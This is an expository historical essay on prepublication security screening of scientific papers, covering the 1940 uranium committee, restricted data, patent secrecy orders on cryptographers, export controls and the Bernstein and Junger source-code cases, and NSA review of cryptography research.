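# Prepublication screening in cryptography and biotechnology, and its lessons for AI research

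## What prepublication screening is and how it began

Prepublication screening means examining a finished or nearly finished scientific paper to decide whether publishing it would endanger security. The examiner may be a government agency, a panel of scientists or a journal editor. American physicists set up the first organised scheme in 1940, for papers on uranium. Later disputes have mostly concerned cryptography and biology. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted to read cryptography papers before they were published. In biology, the worry was that a paper might help somebody make a dangerous germ.

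Security screeners, like peer reviewers, read manuscripts and may ask for changes. But a screener may want to hold a paper back precisely because it is sound, whereas a peer reviewer judges whether the work is sound and worth printing.

Prepublication screening deals with papers that nobody has classified. Classification, the government's formal marking of information as secret, ordinarily covers work that the government does itself or pays for. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006) describes the governing rule for federally funded science, a 1985 presidential directive known as NSDD-189. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the money. Unless a statute provides otherwise, it must not restrict unclassified "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists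 ordinarily publish and share.

Rules about which experiments scientists may do apply earlier still, before there are any results to withhold. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, biologists agreed to put off some experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms and to do others only under stronger containment. Screeners deal with results that already exist, and another laboratory may reach the same results without seeing the withheld paper. This independent rediscovery limits what any screening can achieve.

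### What the government can use

No general law requires American scientists to submit their papers for review before publication. The government has relied on several narrower measures, which differ in whom they bind and in what happens to those who refuse.

A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 forbids a patent applicant from disclosing the invention. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a 1978 order that threatened a computer scientist with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

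Under export law, anyone who sends a controlled item, or technical data about it, to foreigners without the required licence risks fines and prison. Explaining the technology to a foreign student in an American classroom can also count as an export. Fundamental research is exempt, but *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013) notes that research loses the exemption if its funder requires a security review before publication. A university that agrees to screening may therefore need licences for its own foreign researchers, which gives it a legal reason to refuse.

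Grant conditions bind only those who take the money. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic science, required a researcher receiving a cryptography grant to send it any result that might need classifying, and then wait up to sixty days before publishing. Anyone who objects to such a condition can forgo the grant or negotiate, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did over the same wording. These conditions have limited reach because much research is funded by other sources. According to Gottron and Shea, the federal government funded about 53% of US basic research and 39% of applied research in 2011.

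Voluntary review is not legally binding. Under the scheme the NSA ran for cryptography papers from the early 1980s, an author could decline to submit a manuscript, or submit it and ignore the advice. Advice to journals is not binding either. When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory panel, asked two journals in 2011 to leave details out of papers on bird flu, the editors could refuse without penalty.

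Together, these rules leave a large gap. None of the penalties just described applies to a scientist who seeks no patent, takes no federal money and does fundamental research, so the government can only ask for cooperation. Nuclear weapons research is the main exception, and the history of how it became one begins with a voluntary scheme that worked.

### The uranium committee of 1940

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Within weeks physicists saw that if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, there would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted the neutron measurements kept from Nazi Germany. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the plan that he and his friends put to colleagues abroad in the spring of 1939. Authors would send papers to journals to establish the date of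 discovery, and the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, refused, and his refusal was enough to end the plan. His team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, feared losing credit and research money to those who broke it, and thought the Germans and Russians already knew the essentials. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly wrote to their governments.

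In April 1940 the American government still did not want to screen papers itself. When Szilard raised secrecy with the federal uranium committee that month, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged this through the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a committee on publications under Luther Eisenhart, and Breit led its subcommittee on uranium.

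Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account of the bomb project. A journal editor who had doubts about a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to his subcommittee, which included Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print it. Some papers were cleared as harmless, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Neither Smyth nor Weart mentions a written standard, and the decisions seem to have rested on the judgement of half a dozen people who knew the field.

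Breit offered deferred credit to physicists who agreed to withhold their papers. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the physicists' public spirit. The credit mattered most to young physicists. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, had already held back his doctoral thesis when it was in proof, and Szilard had proposed extra pay for physicists who had not yet established a reputation.

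Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the scheme, across every field that bore on defence, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary", and no law required it. But authors had less freedom than this suggests, because nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of the *Physical Review*. Once its editor had agreed to the scheme, a physicist who objected had few other places to publish. The government also had some involvement through Lyman Briggs, who chaired the federal uranium committee and sat on Breit's subcommittee.

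The best evidence on whether screening worked concerns carbon. In early 1940 Anderson and Enrico Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite to slow neutrons down. German scientists later made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to scarce heavy water instead. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Fermi had withheld it before Breit's scheme was running, because George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. Szilard likewise talked Louis Turner into delaying his paper on what became plutonium, so personal persuasion did more than the committee to protect the most valuable secrets.

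Some sensitive work was still published. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that reported the first step toward producing plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, and screening that begins only when someone has doubts will miss papers like theirs.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that Igor Kurchatov and his Soviet colleagues noticed fewer fission papers in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder. TIME reported that the academy had publicly announced the censorship and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

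The committee was officially still operating in June 1945, but it had little to review by then because most American physicists had gone into war work, and military secrecy covered their research.

### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, many of those physicists wanted to publish. In February 1946, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and five others signed a statement recommending that research withheld during the war be released wherever security allowed (APS News, 2024).

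Congress was moving the other way, toward tighter control. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of a law, in December 1945, left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", but legislators found that they could not draw the line between the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then strengthened the case for tight control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called restricted data, covering "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. The category excluded only data that the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish.

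Classification officers call restricted data "born classified" because it is secret as soon as it exists, and officials decide only whether to release it. Under the ordinary system, which rests on presidential orders, information becomes secret when an official decides that it should. Restricted data need not come from a government laboratory. By Quist's reading, a private person could work it out alone and then have no right to possess it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death, and passing it on with reason to believe it would be used for that purpose could bring ten years in prison.

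Breit's scheme had relied on editors to send in papers, colleagues to read them and authors to cooperate, whereas the Act applies to everyone, whether or not anyone has read the paper. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

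Despite this secrecy, the Soviet Union had fission and fusion weapons within a few years, with help from wartime espionage.

### Prior restraint

*Scientific American* complied, so no court decided whether the commission could have forced it to. The First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, would have been the obstacle. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and US courts presume such orders unconstitutional. The Supreme Court laid out the basis for this presumption in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it struck down a state law that let judges shut newspapers they found scandalous. The Court said the government could still block publication in rare cases, such as to keep the sailing dates of troopships secret in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

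Courts dislike these orders more than punishment after publication because a judge has to guess at the harm, often relying on the officials who want the ban, and the public never learns what it has missed. A jury that tries someone after publication can look at what the person published and what happened as a result.

In 1979 the government persuaded a federal district court to issue a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist calls this the only time the government has gone to court over restricted data because a private party would not comply. The government dropped the suit after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the case. It remains unsettled whether the born-classified rule can lawfully stop a private citizen from disclosing information.

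This helps explain why the government preferred to make plain requests or to attach conditions to something the author wanted, such as a patent or a grant. By December 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) had covered invention secrecy, cryptography and restricted data in a single report.

### Ciphers and pathogens

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. The key is the information, usually a string of letters or numbers, that sets the cipher for a particular user or message. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic systems.

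The one-time pad is an unbreakable cipher. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) explains that few can use it because the random key must be as long as all the messages the users will ever send, and somebody has to deliver it to both ends in secret. Ciphers with shorter shared keys make delivery easier, but the keys must still be delivered in secret.

Public-key cryptography, which academic researchers made public in 1976, avoids this problem. Each user has two keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them. The keys rely on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a sufficiently large product. A large quantum computer could recover them quickly, and post-quantum cryptography is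 encryption designed to withstand such a machine.

Cryptography papers can make it harder for an intelligence agency to read foreign governments' messages. A paper may give those governments a better cipher, or describe an attack that shows them their current one is weak. Governments keep their own codebreaking successes secret for the same reason. The Allies' reading of German ciphers in the Second World War stayed secret for nearly thirty years after the war ended.

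In biology, a pathogen is an agent, such as a virus or bacterium, that causes disease. Its transmissibility is how readily it passes from one host to another, which is separate from how ill it makes them. For example, by February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases of H5N1 bird flu and 364 deaths, yet nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily between people. An enhanced pathogen is one that researchers have altered so that it spreads more easily or does more harm. Altering pathogens in this way is a main example of dual-use research of concern, which is life science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

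Screeners in either field can choose an option between publishing a paper in full and suppressing it. Redaction means publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Controlled access means giving those details only to vetted people, much as Breit did with his short list of readers.

### The episodes in order

- **1977–1978:** An NSA employee, writing on his own account, warns an engineering society that its cryptography symposium may break export law. The Patent Office imposes secrecy orders on two private inventions and then lifts them.
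- **1980–1982:** The National Science Foundation adds a review clause to a cryptography grant, and the NSA begins voluntary review of papers.
- **1985:** NSDD-189 makes classification the normal means of restricting federally funded fundamental research.
- **2003:** Thirty-two editors of leading scientific journals issue a statement on papers that others could misuse.
- **2011–2012:** The NSABB asks for redaction of two bird flu papers, then changes its mind, and both appear.
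- **2012–2013:** Federal agencies start to review dangerous pathogen research at the funding stage.
- **Late 2026:** The NSA asks AI companies to pause work on breaking encryption.

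## Secrecy orders and export licences in cryptography

In the 1970s the American government had two ways to stop a private cryptographer from sharing a result. It could issue an order under the Invention Secrecy Act if the cryptographer sought a patent, or it could use export law, which classed cipher equipment as military. Congress wrote both laws with weapons in mind. People argued for more than twenty years over whether the laws could also apply to mathematics done at a university, and the courts never fully settled the question.

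### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and the government publishes the description. The case for secrecy orders starts with this disclosure. The House Committee on Government Operations cites an example a Navy patent lawyer gave Congress in 1950, a hull paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months instead of six. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but a patent application "is a book which tells the complete story".

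Examiners with security clearances check every application that reaches the Patent Office against lists of sensitive technologies from the defence agencies. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that the most recent list the public can read dates from 1971. That list included solar generators and inflatable boats. The government has blacked out almost everything in the later lists it has released, so an inventor cannot look up whether a device is likely to receive a secrecy order.

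When an examiner finds a match, a government agency with a property interest in the invention can ask for a secrecy order. If no agency has such an interest, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defence agencies whenever he thinks disclosure "might" harm national security. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental", the commissioner must issue the order. He can try to dissuade the agency, for instance by pointing out that the invention is already in print, but he cannot refuse. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 and issued 243 orders. Of these orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings, so the applicants knew what to expect, and 43 covered applications without markings.

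A secrecy order withholds the patent and binds the applicant and anyone else who knows of the invention. It stays in force even if the applicant abandons the application. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three kinds of order. The mildest lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and blocks only disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another requires the applicant to handle the application like any other classified document. A general order covers all other cases, including requests from agencies outside the Defense Department.

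Anyone who wilfully breaks a secrecy order may lose the patent and be fined or imprisoned. By 1980 the Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone under this provision.

A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency behind it can renew it any number of times by affirming that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act suspended this yearly review during national emergencies, and the emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979. When the agencies then had to review their orders, they renewed about 3,300, including one on a patent application from 1933.

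An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the Patent Office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency that requested the order. That agency decides the petition. If it refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980, three appeals reached the Secretary, and in each case the order was no longer in force by the time the Secretary would have ruled.

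The Act also provides for "just compensation", which an inventor can claim once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and had turned down ten. Defence agencies reasoned that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing when the government chose not to buy. An inventor with civilian customers, however, had to prove the invention's value without being free to describe it to them.

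Some inventors did receive compensation. Otto Halpern, a wartime physicist, devised a coating that hid objects from radar, and in about 1959 the government settled his claim for $305,000. His case is also one of the better arguments for the Act, because a patent would have given a working method to any state that wanted one. The official who reviewed the coating's secrecy in October 1945 knew that Germany had tried to make something similar and had fallen well short, and he saw no immediate commercial use for it.

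### How many orders are in force

The figures below are the latest official counts from the Patent Office, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Private inventors, whom officials call "John Does", work without government sponsorship.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
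| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Over the five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about 11%. The counts do not show what share of the 6,471 orders in force applies to private inventors. The only figures for fiscal 2025 are secondhand. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, puts the total in force at 6,543 and the new private orders at 18, without naming a source.

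The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new secrecy orders in 2024. The NSA requested two that year and none in the four years before, so it now rarely uses a power that caused it a great deal of trouble in 1978.

### The orders on Davida, Nicolai and Shamir

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a device to protect computers from intruders. A National Science Foundation grant supported his work, and the university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida, one of his students and the foundation received a secrecy order in the post, issued at the NSA's request. The order contained no explanation of what the danger was, how long the restriction would last or how to appeal, and it allowed Davida to discuss his device only with agents of the US government.

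He could hardly have complied. The order required him to name everyone who had received his technical report, but the departmental secretary might have sent a copy to anybody who asked. He had also put some of the material in a grant proposal. He first heard of the order in a telephone call, and several students waiting in his office could hear his side of the conversation. The chancellor of the university protested to the National Science Foundation, newspapers across the country ran the story, and in June the Patent Office lifted the order.

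Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and colleagues, who hoped to sell it to ordinary telephone and radio users. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted this order in October 1978 and granted the patent in February 1980.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, gave different explanations for the two orders. He called Davida's a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested secrecy for material already in the open literature, and the agency had no internal way to challenge their decision. In Nicolai's case, the agency's reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and Inman himself had decided to err on the side of security. Afterwards he required a board of the agency's most senior staff to approve any request for a secrecy order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven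 orders in force, and six of them covered cipher inventions from the 1930s.

Inman denied that he had interfered with academic freedom. He argued that someone who seeks a patent wants to profit from an idea, and that if Davida had simply published in a journal "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". This is correct as a description of the Act. Davida, who later dissented from the NSA's voluntary review scheme, answered that universities spend patent income on research and so depend less on government money.

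The NSA's new board had no authority over the armed services. In July 1986 Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on an identification scheme that let a person or a smart card prove knowledge of a secret without revealing anything about it. They presented the work at conferences in Israel, Europe and the United States during the rest of that year. On 6 January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered them to keep the scheme secret. They had to warn every American who had seen it about the penalties for disclosing it, and report every foreigner who had seen it, including their own colleagues in Israel. Researchers and reporters protested, and the Patent Office withdrew the order within weeks. Many cryptographers credited the NSA with the withdrawal, though the agency did not comment.

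The secrecy orders on Davida's and Shamir's work both failed because people outside the government already had the information. A defence reviewer sees the application but may not know who else has seen the invention. Nestor argues that the problem has grown since 2013, when a change in patent law widened the exceptions that let inventors disclose an invention before applying for a patent. An order issued after such a disclosure protects very little.

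### The House committee's conclusions

In December 1980, after nine months of study, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that invention secrecy was a wartime practice that had continued into peacetime without anyone working out a reason for it. It called the agency head's opinion, on which secrecy orders rested, a "subjective and absolute" standard, weaker than the President's standard for classifying the government's own documents. The burden fell on inventors outside the defence world, who had to choose between publishing without patent protection and applying for a patent at the risk of losing control of the idea. The committee thought their right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

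The committee also objected to the way the Patent Office circulated applications. The committee read the Act to mean that when one agency holds a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for secrecy. The NSA would then have no right to request an order on a cipher that belonged partly to the National Science Foundation. The Patent Office read the Act differently, and one of its officials testified that it would impose an order at the NSA's request even if the foundation had paid for the work and required its publication.

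The committee found no law that gave the NSA control over cryptography research and no evidence that private ideas about ciphers were "born classified" like nuclear data. It warned that regulations and agreements might give such ideas that status anyway if Congress did nothing.

Among other changes, the committee wanted Congress to justify secrecy orders in peacetime, replace the standard of an agency head's opinion with a more demonstrable one, and consider letting the Commissioner of Patents refuse a request for an order. The main features it criticised remain. According to the USPTO, an agency head's opinion still obliges the commissioner to issue an order, and the defence agency still decides any petition against it.

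### When a lecture counts as an export

An inventor can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. Export law was harder to avoid because scientists could break it by discussing their research.

Export rules cover technical data as well as equipment, because banning the sale of a missile achieves little if anyone may send the blueprints abroad. For a time in the 1950s, the Commerce Department applied the rules so broadly that American scientists had to stamp "Export license not required" on unclassified letters to colleagues overseas.

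The State Department separately controlled exports of military goods under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose munitions list included cryptographic devices and speech scramblers. The rules also covered technical data. This meant either unclassified information that someone could use to design, make or operate an item on the list, or technology that advanced the state of the art in a field of military importance. Even a talk at a symposium inside the United States could be an export if foreigners attended.

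Published information was exempt from export licensing, but a footnote made the author responsible for obtaining any government approval needed to publish it. A cryptographer could read the rules as saying that publishing a paper without approval might be a crime, even though the paper could be exported without a licence once it was published.

On 7 July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the publications staff of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that the institute might be breaking the arms regulations with its journals and conferences on cryptography. He gave only a home address, but reporters soon found out that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative, as a member of the institute, but the recipients had no way to know that at the time. IEEE staff passed on the warning and suggested that authors clear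 their papers with the State Department.

The next large meeting was an information theory symposium at Cornell University that October. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, was due to attend with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, who had papers to present. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers, who thought publication was lawful and said the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but that he could go to prison if convicted. They advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case could wreck a career that had barely started. So Hellman read the papers himself while the students stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

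In February 1980 the Commerce Department did enforce its rules against a conference. It made the American Vacuum Society withdraw its invitations to Soviet and East European scientists for a meeting in California on a new kind of computer memory. The Chinese delegates were already on their way, and Commerce let them in after the State Department intervened, but every foreigner had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Soviet bloc.

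The Commerce Department had itself just advised Congress against monitoring scientific publications. It estimated that Americans had published 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978. It thought monitoring them would cost a great deal and achieve little, because foreigners rarely learn to make something from reading alone, without help from people who know how. Ciphers may be an exception, since a complete mathematical description is most of what a competent programmer needs to implement one.

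That same month, the State Department tried to calm cryptographers by announcing that its rules did not cover basic theoretical research or general mathematics, and that the troublesome footnote did not require them to submit papers before publication. But it still claimed authority over algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" and required approval before anyone explained controlled data to foreigners at a conference. Public-key cryptography was both basic mathematics and an advanced application, so the announcement did little to settle whether the rules covered its inventors' work.

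### The Justice Department's memorandum of 1978

By then the government's own lawyers had told it that the rules were probably unlawful. On 11 May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent an opinion to Frank Press, the President's science adviser. The opinion addressed whether the arms regulations could restrict ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed without government money or supervision.

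John Harmon, who signed the opinion, found almost no case law. The closest comparison was the Atomic Energy Act's control of nuclear information, and nobody seemed to have challenged that on free speech grounds either. He therefore reasoned from the general law on prior restraint that requiring scientists to get a licence before disclosing an idea restrains speech, whatever the government calls it. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, the censor in any such licensing scheme must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and bear the burden of proof there. The court must then rule promptly. The arms regulations did not meet these requirements, and they let officials refuse a licence on grounds as broad as world peace or foreign policy.

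Harmon concluded that the regulations were unconstitutional "insofar as they establish a prior restraint" on privately developed cryptographic ideas, and cryptographers often cited his memorandum against the NSA. But he also thought Congress might lawfully require cryptographic papers to be submitted for review, as the NSA wanted, if the requirement came with proper procedural safeguards and precise guidelines on what it covered.

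The NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with the opinion. Inman argued that the rules were not unconstitutionally vague, and he could point to *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a case about missile parts in which a federal appeals court had rejected a First Amendment challenge to the same regulations. But the court had read the regulations narrowly, as covering only data closely related to specific items on the munitions list. The Justice Department reviewed the ruling that August and kept to its view, writing that Edler helped justify controls on blueprints but did not settle what the government could do about cryptographic ideas.

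Inman's practical case was stronger than his legal one. He argued that publications could help foreign governments improve their ciphers and could reveal principles that American ciphers relied on. The harm would be real, but the NSA could not prove it in public without making it worse. Hellman replied that the countries whose messages the NSA could still read were mostly poor ones, which were already fixing their ciphers. He also argued that the United States, as the most computerised country, had the most to lose from weak encryption at home. Neither man could settle the dispute, because the evidence about whose messages the NSA could read was secret.

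The House committee made the memorandum public in February 1980, almost two years after it was written. In the meantime, cryptographers were deciding whether to risk prosecution under rules that the Justice Department had privately judged unconstitutional.

### The Progressive case

No prosecutor brought a case against a cryptographer, so the closest legal test was the government's suit over an article about the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that lasts until a full trial.

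Warren treated the article differently from the Pentagon Papers partly because it described a weapon rather than history. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed injunctions, whereas in 1971 no statute had authorised the government to ask for a ban. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, whose victims would have no use for that freedom.

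This is the best argument for prior restraint on scientific information, but it could be used to support almost any claim of catastrophe. The Pentagon Papers case gave judges some reason to doubt such claims. Ben Bagdikian, who ran the *Washington Post*'s research during the case, described how the government presented its worst example of the harm that publication would do. A courier brought an appeals judge a sealed message from the director of the NSA containing an intercepted North Vietnamese naval order. The government claimed that printing the order would cost American lives. A *Post* reporter in the room found the same text in a volume of 1968 Senate hearings that the government itself had published.

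The *Progressive* case ended in a similar way. In September 1979, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much the same information. The government stopped trying to block the article, and the magazine ran it in November. In a final settlement in September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute and released most of the secret court papers. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, and the magazine had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

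The only decision in the case, then, was one trial judge's finding that the government was likely to win. It was a weaker precedent for cryptographers than it looked, because Warren had relied on the Atomic Energy Act and no comparable statute covers ciphers.

### Source code in court

The question Harmon had raised reached the courts in the 1990s, in cases about computer programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read and a computer can translate into instructions it can run. Source code for a cipher therefore states an idea precisely and is also nearly a working device.

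Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them without a licence. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition, and in 1993 it extended that ruling to everything he had submitted, including the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995. The department then said it had meant to restrict only the code, never the paper.

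The government argued that it wanted to control what the code did, not what it expressed. A foreign agency could feed Snuffle into a computer and encrypt its messages without understanding the code. On this view, nobody needed a licence to discuss how encryption works, but a working encryption program still required one even if it came with an explanation. Bernstein's side answered that cryptographers state their ideas in code because English is too vague, just as economists use equations, and that a reader can learn from code and criticise it.

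Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing of cryptographic software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton was then moving control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce issued similar rules, and in August 1997 Patel held that those were unconstitutional too.

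The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her last decision by two votes to one. The majority's objections closely resembled Harmon's: officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security, they faced no firm deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The two judges said their ruling covered source code in which scientists express ideas, and stressed that they were not calling all software speech. The dissenting judge thought that source code is mainly a tool, and that its occasional use for teaching should not invalidate the whole system of controls.

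People usually remember this ruling, but it has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The rehearing never took place. The government issued new rules in January 2000, the case went back to Patel's court, and in 2003 she dismissed it because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of prosecution. Her earlier decisions remain on record, but a trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts.

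Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought the other main case. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. The distinction had some practical basis, since somebody has to type or scan printed code before it will run, but that would take an afternoon at most.

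Junger lost at first, in 1998, when the trial judge held that source code is mostly functional and upheld the rules. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, reversed him. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike the Ninth Circuit panel, it did not strike down the export rules. It said that code's practical function matters when a court weighs how much regulation to allow, accepted that national security might justify some, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules. *Junger* still stands, but it did not settle how far the government may restrict source code.

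### What the rules exempt

The rules of 14 January 2000 removed most of the restrictions the two men were fighting. Anyone could now post encryption source code on the internet without a licence or prior review, provided that the code was publicly available and carried no royalties on products made with it. The author only had to send the government a copy or a web address by the time of posting. Companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Because the government changed the old rule, which it might have failed to defend in court, no court decided whether that rule was lawful.

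Today the Commerce Department's regulations do not apply to "published" information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Information in journals, libraries, open conferences and public websites qualifies. So does a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers, as long as the author intends to publish it. Sending a paper out for publication therefore no longer counts as a possible export in itself, which resolves the question raised by the old footnote. Encryption source code has separate rules, but since 2021 an author who posts it publicly has had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography, roughly a method that no standards body has adopted and nobody has published.

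A separate exemption, worded much like NSDD-189, covers fundamental research. It applies even before the work is finished, so a professor can discuss an unfinished cipher with a foreign student. The State Department's arms rules, which still cover military cipher and codebreaking systems, have similar exemptions. Other countries may set different limits. In 2012, for example, the Dutch government required an export licence for a virology paper.

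The American exemptions apply only to work intended for publication. They don't cover a company that finds a way to break a cipher and keeps it as a trade secret, and the company may need a licence before its staff explain the work to a foreign colleague, even one in the same office.

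## Voluntary review of cryptography papers by the NSA

Secrecy orders and export rules gave the NSA little control over mathematicians who wrote papers but never sought patents. Most of them needed funding, however, and much of it came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSA first took an interest in the NSF's grants, and later in the papers themselves.

### The grants dispute

In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could lawfully fund cryptography research. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true. Within a week they replied that they could find no such law and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the episode as an attempt by the NSA to stop all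 NSF grants for cryptology, but the memos that the House Committee on Government Operations collected show only that a grantee made the legal claim.

In April 1977, two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. When he told them what the lawyers had found, they dropped the point, remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but he would not accept secret reviews, in which the agency would advise him to reject a proposal for reasons it could not disclose.

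The two sides soon described this agreement differently. The NSA thanked the foundation for its willingness to consider "the security implications of grant applications". Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, wrote in an internal memo that he had not agreed to this and wanted only the agency's opinion of the applications' technical quality. He later told the NSA that its comments would go into the file like any other review, and that applicants could ask for copies. In April 1978 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants, although some NSA officials had expressed concern about particular grants.

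In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the director of the National Science Foundation, proposed that the NSA run a small programme of unclassified grants, worth perhaps $2–3 million, so that the foundation could leave the sensitive topics to it. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the idea "most attractive", but did not act on it for nearly two years.

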